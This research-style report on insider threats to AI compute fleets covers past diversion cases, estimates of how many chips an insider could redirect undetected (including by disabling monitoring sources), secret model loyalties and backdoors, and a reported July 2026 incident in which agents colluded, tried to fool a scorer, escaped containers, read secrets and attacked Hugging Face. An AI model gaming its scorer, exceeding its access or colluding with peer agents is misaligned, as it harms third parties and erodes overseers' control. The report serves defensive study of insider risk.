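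CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired Jonathan Khoo as a contractor in January 2018 to archive data and support software. He installed cryptocurrency mining scripts on two high-performance computers. Other bodies, such as the Royal Australian Navy, also used these computers, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020). CSIRO noticed that something was seriously impairing its systems and called the police, who searched Khoo's home in March.

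Khoo had mined about A$9,400 worth of the cryptocurrencies Ethereum and Monero. This cost CSIRO at least A$76,000, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), so Khoo gained about 12 cents for every dollar CSIRO lost. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 months in the community, including 300 hours of unpaid work.

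These cases may be a poor guide to what an insider would do with accelerators now. Ethereum ended mining in 2022, and competitive bitcoin mining needs chips built for that purpose. The most valuable use of a diverted accelerator is probably training or running AI models. Nearly all other computing jobs at an AI lab do the same, so an unauthorised job would stand out much less than mining software did at CSIRO.

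### Servers that went to China

The largest alleged diversion by staff involved servers that had not yet been installed in any fleet. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China without the required American export licences. All three were connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

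According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for itself, and a shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say false documents helped the orders through Supermicro's internal approval. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

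When Supermicro's compliance staff came to check the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports that his trial has moved to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three.

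Prosecutors gave the value of the servers, $510 million, but not the number of chips. If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000 to $500,000, that amount would buy about 8,000 to 14,000 GPUs. This is less than 1% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents, but it would still be enough for a serious AI company, and the new holder keeps the hardware.

Supermicro's servers were supposed to leave the building, so its staff could divert them by falsifying the paperwork about where they were going. A data-centre technician who removed a rack from a working cluster, by contrast, would set off alerts as soon as its machines stopped responding. At a cloud company, the closest equivalent to the Supermicro scheme would be fraud in purchasing, delivery or the disposal of old equipment.

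### Disruption compared with diversion

| Case | Access | What it affected | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 (extent disputed) | Intern's login to a shared cluster | One or two research projects, the first with under 100 GPUs | Ten days to four months | 8 million yuan claimed, 500,000 awarded |
| Beijing company, 2024 | Old login that still worked | 89 terabytes in one department's folder | Over 17 hours | 204,000 yuan awarded |
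| Cisco, 2018 | Key kept after resigning | 456 virtual machines | Up to two weeks' outage | Over $2.4 million |
| Sarov, 2017 | Staff access | Unused computers, mostly at night | About five months | $17,700 |
| CSIRO, 2018 | Contractor's support access | Two high-performance computers | About two months at most | At least A$76,000 |
| Supermicro, 2024–25 (one guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, one a fugitive when charged) | Authority over sales, with outside partners | Servers worth up to $2.5 billion | About two years | Supermicro received payment for the servers |

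On a small scale, disruption took at least as much access as diversion. Khoo and Tian both used logins that came with fairly junior jobs. As the number of chips grows, disruption takes comparatively less access. In a training run on 1,000 machines, an insider who tampers with one machine can hold up the whole run, because the others wait for its results. To divert 1,000 machines, an insider has to obtain all of them, which the quota and the scheduler make difficult.

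Disrupting machines also takes less of an insider's time than diverting them. Wang's command went on deleting files after he had gone home, and Cisco spent up to two weeks repairing the damage from Ramesh's code. Someone who diverts machines has to keep the job running and get its results out. At Sarov, the engineers reportedly connected an isolated machine to the internet to get their results out, which exposed them.

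Diverting computing power can be easier to hide than disrupting it, at least while there is idle capacity. The Sarov group used computers that nobody needed at night and carried on for months. Khoo's mining lasted about two months at most before CSIRO noticed the effect on its systems. A saboteur's damage shows almost at once, but the victims may mistake it for an ordinary fault, as Tian's colleagues say they did.

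The Supermicro case is the only one in which the alleged diversion reached the scale of a large AI cluster, and it required a senior executive, a front company, forged records and a warehouse of fake servers. Six cases are too few to show how often diversion or disruption succeeds, but they suggest that operators should expect a junior employee to be able to interrupt far more computing power than the employee could divert.

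### No known case at a frontier fleet

There is no public case of an insider diverting a large part of a frontier AI fleet or shutting one down, leaving aside AI agents that have misused their developers' computers.

The absence of public reports is fairly good evidence that no very large diversion has happened. A tenth of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 170,000 H100s. If an insider had diverted that much for a month, training runs would have stalled and managers would have asked where the chips were. Too many people would have noticed for the company to be confident of keeping it quiet. If an insider had deliberately shut down a similar amount, customers would have noticed within minutes, although the company might have called it a technical fault.

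The same reasoning fails for smaller amounts. One chip in a thousand from that fleet would be 1,700 H100s, with over a hundred times the computing power of the Sarov supercomputer. Hardware faults and gaps between jobs probably take more chips than that out of use on an ordinary day. A researcher who used that many under the name of an approved experiment might never be noticed.

The lack of known cases proves little about how rare such diversion is. Suppose that 2,000 people have been able to divert this much computing power for three years, or 6,000 person-years in total. If three cases were expected in that time, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The record is therefore strong evidence only against rates above three cases in 6,000 person-years, or one case a year among the 2,000 people. If only one case in ten becomes public, the record is consistent with even ten cases a year.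 The figure of 2,000 is a guess, but any plausible number gives much the same result, because fleets of this size have existed for only a few years.

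## Estimating how much computing power one person could redirect

No public study appears to have measured how much computing power one employee could redirect. Any estimate has to rely on published data about how companies share their clusters, and on assumptions about how many chips a person could take and how soon somebody would notice.

### How companies share a cluster

Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of jobs on two of the company's research clusters, one with about 16,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs and one with about 8,000. Each project has a quota. Once a job has run for two hours, a higher-priority job can take its GPUs, and no job may run for more than seven days. Someone who wanted GPUs for a month would have to submit the job at least five times and put up with interruptions. On the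 larger cluster, over 40% of training jobs use a single GPU. Jobs of about 4,000 GPUs make up less than 1% of jobs but use 12% of the computing time.

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger record from the Chinese company Alibaba, covering six months of work on 155,410 GPUs used by 81 departments. A department cannot request more than its quota. It pays more for high-priority jobs, which keep their chips, and less for low-priority ones, which the scheduler can evict. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that 78% of requests in the same records were for one GPU and only 0.73% were for more than eight. The largest generative-AI job used over 2,000 GPUs at once and more than 800,000 GPU-hours in total.

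Frontier labs probably have a higher proportion of very large jobs. Alibaba's records leave out the training of its biggest models, which normally happens on separate clusters. Wongpanich and colleagues found that the share of Google's jobs using the largest numbers of chips grew within a year. The size of a 1,000-chip job would stand out less on a cluster mostly taken up by a few huge jobs.

How much of a cluster is idle depends on what counts as idle. Meta's clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilisation. Alibaba raised the share of GPUs assigned to a job from 68% to 93%, largely by offering spare capacity to low-priority jobs. But a chip assigned to a job can still do very little. At Alibaba, the median GPU answering live requests has only 6% of its processing units busy. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a median utilisation of about 52% for Microsoft's production clusters. *DeepShare*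 (2026) describes a university cluster of 219 GPUs that averaged 19.8%.

Chips can sit idle while people wait for them. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports 29% utilisation on a cluster where the median request for several GPUs waited two days. Teams reserve chips for busy hours, failures and big events, and keep them when demand is low. Alibaba's idle reserve reaches 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, which means about 10,000 GPUs if the figure is hourly.

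Many legitimate jobs also hold chips without producing anything. Zhang and Liao found that 53% of the job executions they studied had GPUs assigned but never became ready to run. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on a Japanese cluster used to develop language models, the jobs that took up the most GPU time were ones that users later cancelled. An operator who investigated every job that held chips without producing anything would therefore spend most of the time investigating innocent people.

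### The formula and a worked example

The number of arithmetic operations that a group of chips performs is

C = n × p × u × t

where n is the number of accelerators, p is the peak number of operations each can perform per second, u is the fraction of that peak they achieve, and t is the time in seconds.

This example uses a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, with p = 10^15 and u = 0.4. The value of p is close to the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The value of u assumes well-written software and a large training job. u is a stricter measure than the utilisation figures above, because a chip can be busy the whole time and still perform far fewer operations than its peak speed allows.

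A researcher who uses 256 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, gets

256 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 operations

This is slightly less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The table compares it with two larger cases.

| Hypothetical case | Chips | Time | Chip-days | Operations | Share of a 10^26 training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher using a quota | 256 | 30 days | 7,680 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.27% |
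| Administrator hiding chips | 1,000 | 30 days | 30,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0% |
| Someone holding the whole cluster | 100,000 | 1 day | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5% |

To reach 10^26 operations, the researcher would need about 31 years and the administrator nearly eight. The whole cluster would take 29 days.

10^26 is a fair comparison because leading models need close to that much. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish added that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) attributes the same limit to Anthropic's article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and notes that the count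 includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

The word "most" means that Anthropic's largest models could have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggests 3 × 10^26 for one of them, which would cut each share in the table to a third. But Nesov also guesses that better training methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective, so the same number of diverted chips could produce a stronger model than before.

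The result depends far more on the number of chips than on u. Raising u from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the result by a quarter, whereas the number of chips in the table ranges from 256 to 100,000.

### How long a diversion could last

The table leaves out the chance of getting caught. Suppose somebody has the same chance, h, of noticing and stopping a diversion on each day it runs. The diversion is certain to run on the first day, runs on the second with probability 1 − h, on the third with probability (1 − h)^2, and so on. These probabilities add up to an expected duration of 1/h days, so n chips yield about n/h chip-days.

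If h is 0.05, a diversion of 1,000 chips lasts 20 days on average and yields about 20,000 chip-days, or 6.9 × 10^23 operations. Someone who seizes all 100,000 chips but loses them after an hour gets about 4,200 chip-days, about a fifth as much.

The 5% daily chance of discovery and the one-hour seizure are both assumptions, but the conclusion holds over a fairly wide range of values. Diverting 1,000 chips yields more computing time than seizing the whole cluster for an hour as long as the daily chance of discovery is below 24%. At 5%, the seizure would have to last almost five hours to match the diversion.

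The administrator in the table keeps 1,000 chips for 30 days. If the chance of detection is 5% a day, the chance of lasting that long is 21%. Someone who planned to stop after 30 days would keep the chips for about 16 days on average.

Taking more chips increases the yield only if the chance of discovery grows more slowly than the number of chips. For example, if taking 10,000 chips raised h to 0.5, the diversion would last two days on average and yield the same 20,000 chip-days as before. In practice, the chance probably jumps once the insider has used all the unassigned chips, because every further chip has to come from someone else's job. If 7% of the hypothetical cluster were unassigned, as at Alibaba, those chips would run out at 7,000.

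### Why people notice large seizures

The people whose jobs stop are likely to notice first. Kokolis and colleagues describe Meta's clusters as fully loaded and say that any downtime is "a major event" because of the queues it causes. A single 1,024-GPU job there failed and restarted 35 times, and because it had high priority, it pushed other jobs off their chips 548 times, affecting over 7,000 GPUs.

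Missed deadlines can also reveal that computing power is being redirected. If the whole hypothetical cluster were unavailable for a day, every project on it would lose a day. If an insider took 1,000 chips spread evenly across the projects, each would slow by about 1%, which staff could easily attribute to ordinary hardware faults.

Power readings could reveal a large seizure but probably not a small one. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Meiyi Li, 2026) modelled the power use of Alibaba's 155,410 GPUs from the company's usage records. They averaged about 55.8 megawatts, and power use typically varied by 3.4 megawatts between the highest and lowest hours of a day. At that average, 1,000 GPUs use about 0.36 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the daily variation. A meter for the whole site would not detect a seizure of that size, but a meter on the right row of machines might. If somebody seized the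 whole cluster, power use would drop when everyone's jobs stopped and rise again as the new ones started.

The company's total bill is also a poor way to detect the diversion of 1,000 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, using them for 30 days costs about $1.4 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion every 30 days, to which the diversion would add 0.04%. A single department's bill would show the diversion more clearly. Alibaba bills departments according to what they request, so an extra $1.4 million could stand out to a manager who knows what the department should be running.

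Research spending is harder to check than spending on customer services, because chips that serve customers should produce matching revenue, while an experiment may legitimately produce nothing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A diverted job that looked like an experiment would therefore be one among many legitimate experiments.

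More detailed records would help a company look for diverted chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its owner, chip type, running time, code and data, so that outsiders can verify that a company has slowed its research. They think strict auditing could limit the error in the totals to about 6%, even if people tried to deceive the auditors. On the hypothetical cluster, 6% is 6,000 chips, so an auditor who looked only at the totals could miss a diversion of 1,000 chips. To catch it, someone would have to question the individual entry.

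The totals that companies publish are even less useful here. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power, but a few hidden jobs would hardly change such a summary.

### What diverted chips are good for

Running an existing model is the easiest use for scattered chips. Each copy needs enough chips to hold the model weights, often on a single machine or a few machines close together, and the copies don't need to exchange data. If the scheduler takes back some of the chips, only the copies on those chips stop.

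A rough calculation shows how many copies of a model 1,000 chips could run. Suppose that a large model needs 10^12 operations to produce one token, a piece of text that is usually a short word or part of one. Suppose also that u falls to 0.1, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The 1,000 chips would then produce 100,000 tokens a second, enough to run 2,000 copies continuously at 50 tokens a second each. These copies could write software, look for security flaws or send fraudulent messages, though an insider would need access to the model's weights to run them.

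An insider could use the same chips to adapt an existing model, for instance by training it further on examples of a task or training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This normally takes far less computing power than training the original model, so even the researcher's 256 chips could be plenty.

Training a large new model is much harder. The chips need fast connections because they combine their results after each step. At Alibaba, one network switch connects 256 to 512 GPUs, and in a test there, chips exchanged results 27% faster when they shared a switch. The researcher's 256 chips could fit under one switch, but the administrator's 1,000 would need at least two. If the administrator used leftover chips from across the cluster, the job could run much more slowly than the formula predicts with u = 0.4.

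Breakdowns are another obstacle. At Meta, a 1,024-GPU job ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure. Kokolis and colleagues project 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes for 131,072. On those figures, a single job using the whole hypothetical cluster would fail about every 18 minutes. Companies manage this with frequent checkpoints, spare machines and engineers on call. An insider working in secret would lack most of that help, and someone might investigate the repeated failures.

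Some chip-days are therefore more useful than others. Holding the whole cluster for one day yields 100,000 chip-days, but these are less useful for training than the same number from 3,333 well-connected chips over 30 days. A one-hour seizure would barely leave time to start a large training job. It would be more useful for running an existing model briefly or for stopping everyone else from using the cluster.

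### Which roles could reach which case

A researcher could reach the 256-chip case with ordinary permissions if the team's quota is large enough, which seems likely for some people at a frontier lab. OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If 2,000 researchers shared half of them, each would have an average of 425, though both the number of researchers and the share are guesses. The researcher would still have to explain the use of the chips to colleagues who expected results from them, and would usually have to give up approved work to free the chips.

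The 1,000-chip case is more realistic for a cluster administrator, who could raise a quota, invent a project or keep some machines out of normal use. In the hypothetical cluster, 1,000 chips would fill 125 eight-chip machines. Meta's larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand machine-days, which on 12,500 machines would mean about 81 failures a day. If repairs took two days, about 160 machines would be out of service at any time. If the administrator pretended that another 125 were broken, that number would rise by more than three-quarters. Someone responsible for repairs would probably notice the increase, but a researcher waiting for chips might not.

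Reliability engineers are among the few technical staff who might be able to access a whole cluster at once, although approval rules may stop them from doing so alone. To use the cluster rather than just interrupt it, they would also have to install working programs and keep colleagues from reversing the change.

Security engineers have no special right to use chips, but those who can grant permissions may be able to redirect as much computing power as in the administrator's case. A data-centre technician cannot normally redirect the amount in any of the three cases.

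An engineer at a cloud company might have rights over machines that several AI labs rent. The number of machines is a misleading guide to how much computing power the engineer could redirect, because they are often already full of the customers' jobs. If the engineer took 1,000 rented chips from a lab, the lab could see that they were missing. Capacity that the cloud company has not yet rented out is an easier target.

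An executive who decides allocations could reach all three cases, and could keep the chips for longer than the table assumes.

### Where the estimate may be too low

The estimate of 1,000 hidden chips could be far too low for a fleet with a lot of idle capacity. Before Alibaba opened its spare capacity to low-priority jobs, about 32% of its GPUs had no job assigned. The same share of the hypothetical cluster would be 32,000 chips. An insider could use them all for 30 days without displacing anyone's jobs and would get 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of a 10^26-operation training run.

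Much of this capacity would be hard to use. Li and colleagues found that idle GPUs were often scattered across machines, lacked enough ordinary processors beside them, or sat too far apart on the network. Operators also have a strong financial reason to look for idle chips. At Alibaba's improved rate of 93%, 7,000 chips on the hypothetical cluster would be unassigned. They could perform 7.3 × 10^24 operations over 30 days if an insider could use every one, but the objection is still a good one. The administrator could plausibly redirect computing power equal to several per cent of a large training run, and possibly more at a company that pays little attention to idle machines.

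Idle chips inside existing reservations are also easy to overlook. A team that runs a customer-facing service may hold thousands of chips overnight for the next day's traffic. A member of that team could use them without requesting more through the scheduler, and the department's bill would stay the same because the department already pays for the reservation. The chips would have to be free again by morning, which suits short jobs better than training.

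An insider may be able to divert more chips unnoticed in a larger fleet. The fleet OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17 of the hypothetical clusters. If the number of chips that someone could hide grew in proportion, it would be 17,000, enough for 18% of a 10^26 run in 30 days. But random variation usually grows more slowly than size because many small ups and downs cancel out. In Meiyi Li's model, the variation in a cluster's power use grew roughly as its average use raised to the exponent 0.66. Applying that to the whole fleet gives about 6,500 chips and 7% of a run. This is a loose analogy, since power readings are only one way to discover a diversion, and one administrator may not have rights over every cluster.

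Staff who control the monitoring could make a diversion last longer. Suppose it could be discovered in three independent ways, such as usage logs, billing and complaints from colleagues, each with a 2% chance per day. The combined daily chance is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9%, so the diversion would last about 17 days on average. Someone who disabled two of the three would extend that to 50 days. If the insider reduced the combined chance to 0.5%, the average would be 200 days, and 1,000 chips would perform 6.9 × 10^24 operations in that time, about 7% of a 10^26-operation training run.

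This makes separate sources of information valuable. A security engineer may be able to alter an alert but not the electricity meter, the finance department's invoices or a colleague's memory of what a row of machines is for. In a small lab, one person might control most of the electronic records. The assumption of a constant daily chance of discovery is also weakest here. Colleagues may get used to an unexplained project and stop asking about it, but a yearly audit or the insider's holiday can suddenly make getting caught much more likely.

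Executives are a different problem because they don't have to hide the chips they redirect. If an executive assigned 20,000 of the hypothetical cluster's chips to a new project, the project would reach 10^26 operations in 145 days. The bill and the power readings would match the executive's instructions, so a daily chance of noticing unusual activity is of little use in such a case.

The number of people involved is a better guide to an executive's limits. A project of that size needs engineers to write the software, repair failures and examine the results. They would have to either believe a false explanation for months or agree to keep quiet. An executive has to persuade fewer people if AI can do more of this work. Dean and Larsen list deception by executives and internal conspiracies hidden from a company's leaders among the risks that would remain even if companies published regular accounts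 of their computing power.

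## How AI changes what one insider can do

AI can do work that an insider would otherwise need colleagues for, so the insider has fewer people to deceive. It may also help an insider find and understand internal material that was previously too scattered to be useful. Some accounts with access to company systems now belong to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Security staff can also use the same models to look for misuse.

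### Searching and understanding internal material

Most staff at a large company can open far more documents, code and old chat messages than they will ever read. Much of this material is safe only because few people know where it is or have time to make sense of it. An AI assistant connected to the company's files removes both obstacles. At three minutes a page, a person would need more than 100 hours to read the two thousand-plus pages Ding copied from Google, while a current model can summarise them in minutes. An engineer who knows only the scheduler can also ask the assistant how billing works, rather than a colleague who might wonder why.

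*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) argues that a lab's own models can "dramatically increase the damage a malicious insider can inflict". It gives reasons but no measurements. Staff often get a model weeks or months before the public does. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from late February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws. Some staff also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of public models. Delaney and colleagues want companies to measure how much more an insider could do with an internal model than with a public one, and to give the results to regulators in confidence.

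AI played a modest role in the known examples. Tian, the ByteDance intern, said that GPT wrote the program he used to stop another intern's jobs, and prosecutors allege that the engineer in the OpenAI recording case asked a "productivity tool" about meeting rooms. Both could probably have done these things without AI.

An AI assistant that works with an employee's own permissions can't open anything the employee couldn't already open, and it usually keeps a record of the questions. This limits the added risk where a company has divided its information carefully. It limits the risk less where the company gave everyone wide read access on the assumption that nobody would read it all, because an assistant can search far more than a person would read. Even there, the assistant mostly helps an insider steal technical knowledge. It helps less with taking compute, because understanding the quota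 system doesn't raise the insider's quota.

### AI labour in place of colleagues

If an insider asks colleagues to help misuse computing power on a large scale, any of them could refuse or report it, but an AI agent given the same work in small pieces may do neither.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Their subject is the seizure of a state, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

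1. Taking power by force or fraud has always needed many people. Soldiers, officials and engineers have to carry out the orders, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will be able to do these people's jobs.
3. Whoever controls the AI systems can decide whom they obey. A head of state could openly replace staff with systems loyal to one person, or the leaders of an AI project could build in a loyalty that nobody else knows about.
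4. A few people may have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which could surpass any human team at hacking, weapons development, strategy and persuasion.
5. A very small group, or even one person, could therefore seize power, including in an established democracy.

The first premise is the least controversial, and it fits the Supermicro case, the largest alleged diversion of AI hardware so far. Prosecutors in that case describe an executive, a manager, a broker and a front company. The second premise is still a forecast for armies and governments, but AI companies have begun to measure it for their own work.

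OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Ten people could do the work of about forty if an agent accomplished as much in a day as a person, but it probably doesn't yet. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI found agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They do well at checking on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

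Agents that succeed at 46% of tasks would complete five in a row without help only about 2% of the time, assuming that success on one doesn't affect the next. Somebody therefore has to correct their work, but one knowledgeable insider might be enough. Agents are also fairly good at monitoring training runs, which an insider running one in secret would otherwise have to do at all hours.

The coup argument is already more plausible when applied to a smaller case, a hidden project on a company's own fleet. Such a project would require AI to replace a team of engineers rather than an army, and AI has advanced furthest in engineering.

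### Models with a secret loyalty

The argument's third premise includes the possibility that an insider secretly trains a model to serve one person. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish this from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work towards that person's goals in any situation, without needing a trigger, and would hide that it was doing so.

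Backdoors already work. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. An insider who can edit training data could presumably add that many. Secret loyalties are harder to create. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme for someone, but that models may gain these abilities soon. OpenAI's agents showed a good deal of agency in July 2026, when hundreds of them organised an attack that nobody had asked for, but they weren't serving any particular person.

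A secret loyalty would be most useful to an insider if the company used the model for its own security. If a lab had a model review quota changes or read the scheduler's logs, an engineer who had trained it to favour their requests could get its help at every checkpoint where the lab used it. Planting the loyalty might take weeks of access to training, but afterwards every copy of the model would have it.

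The insider would still have to hide the model's secret loyalty from colleagues who inspect the training data and test the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend both checks, tighter limits on access to the training systems, and monitoring of the model in use, but consider all of these methods underdeveloped. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also call for audits for secret loyalties.

### Hardware workers, rivals and governments

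Large computing jobs break down often, and many of the repairs need a person in the building, because AI agents can't replace a broken cable. AI labs also rent most of their chips, so a cloud company's staff could cut off a lab whose leader had gone rogue. This dependence on people is a serious obstacle to an open seizure, because the technicians would know about it and could switch the machines off. It is a much smaller obstacle to a secret project, because a technician who replaces a faulty machine usually has no idea what was running on it.

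A person who controlled one hyperscaler's fleet would still face rival companies, governments with their police and courts, and electricity suppliers. All of these could react only after noticing the hidden project, and if it was producing better AI, that person might be getting harder to stop in the meantime. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has a lead that others don't know about.

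OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. To judge insider risk, it would be more useful to know how many people understand what each of the company's large computing jobs is for. An insider would need a very good cover story to hide a project if dozens of people did, but the number could be one or two if agents do most of the work and report to one manager.

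These objections seem strong against a coup by someone at an AI company using today's models. They are weaker against an executive or senior researcher who wants a few thousand chips for a private project, because outsiders would have little to react to.

### The OpenAI incidents of July 2026

Labs increasingly give AI agents permissions that only staff used to have. Delaney and colleagues write that models used inside AI companies often have access to training systems, model weights, security controls and private code, and will need still more access to automate research. The clearest evidence of what agents can do inside a company comes from a case where they started with very little access.

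In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Out of tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service meant for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models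 and data. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR did not examine what agents did to OpenAI's own systems, so this account comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. Agents first gained administrator control of the software-installation service on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the June alert among several warnings that the company missed or did not act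 on. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

The agents got furthest into OpenAI's systems on July 19. In one test run, they broke out of their container and took control of the machine running it. In another, agents based on a different unreleased model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator control of the installation service. Agents also gained full administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster in OpenAI's cloud environment and read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials) from the company's central store. Some of these secrets belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

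Agents also created an administrator account, started programs with high privileges, replaced parts of the live test system with versions they controlled, and set up public network connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. According to OpenAI's timeline for the day, which does not give the number of agents involved, the first alert came at 12:03 and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Most of the damage, including the reading of the secrets, happened between those times.

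In the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and it began rebuilding the cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

The timeline records no case of agents taking accelerators from other jobs. But the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did divert OpenAI's chips, because they used them for a purpose OpenAI had not approved. The diversion was probably small, since 700 copies of a large model need about 350 chips if 1,000 chips can run about 2,000 copies. Nobody had to raise a quota, because the agents already had the chips for the test.

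The test conditions were unusual because OpenAI had told the agents to break into software, removed safeguards that its products have, and trained the main model not to give up. An agent that writes code for a product team isn't told to break into software. But the test agents began with little more than a shared login for installing software, and an agent that already had an administrator's permissions would have had much less to break through.

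### Treating AI models as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations treat AI models with sensitive access like staff with the same access. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper is mainly about the US government, where AI models now run on classified networks, but its argument applies equally to a company with a large accelerator fleet.

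Pistillo and colleagues start from the broad official definition of an insider, which includes people who do harm by accident. AI models now have authorised access, and in experiments they have shown several harmful behaviours, such as sabotage, leaking information and trying to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, though they note that behaviour in an artificial test need not carry over to ordinary use.

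Most official rules on insiders refer to a "person" or "personnel", so a security team could follow them without ever looking at an AI agent's account. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and decide in advance which behaviour will end its access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already partly addresses this. Delaney and colleagues note that its rules on insider threats also cover sabotage by models and their attempts to copy weights out of the company.

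The comparison is useful for managing access, because a stolen file or a deleted training run does the same damage whoever is responsible, and narrower permissions help in either case. It is a poor guide to predicting and discouraging misuse.

AI insiders can differ from human ones in motive. Investigators who vet people look for pressures such as debts, grievances and foreign ties, none of which OpenAI's agents had. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat the scorer and because they tended to help their "peers". A background check would not have predicted this, though testing might have, if someone had thought to give many agents an impossible task and a way to communicate.

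Deterrence also mostly fails with AI agents. A prison sentence for one engineer may discourage others, and most employees want to keep their jobs, but there is little reason to think that threatening to shut down an agent has a similar effect. Developers can train a model to behave differently, which they can't do with staff, but training may also teach it to behave well only where its actions appear likely to be checked.

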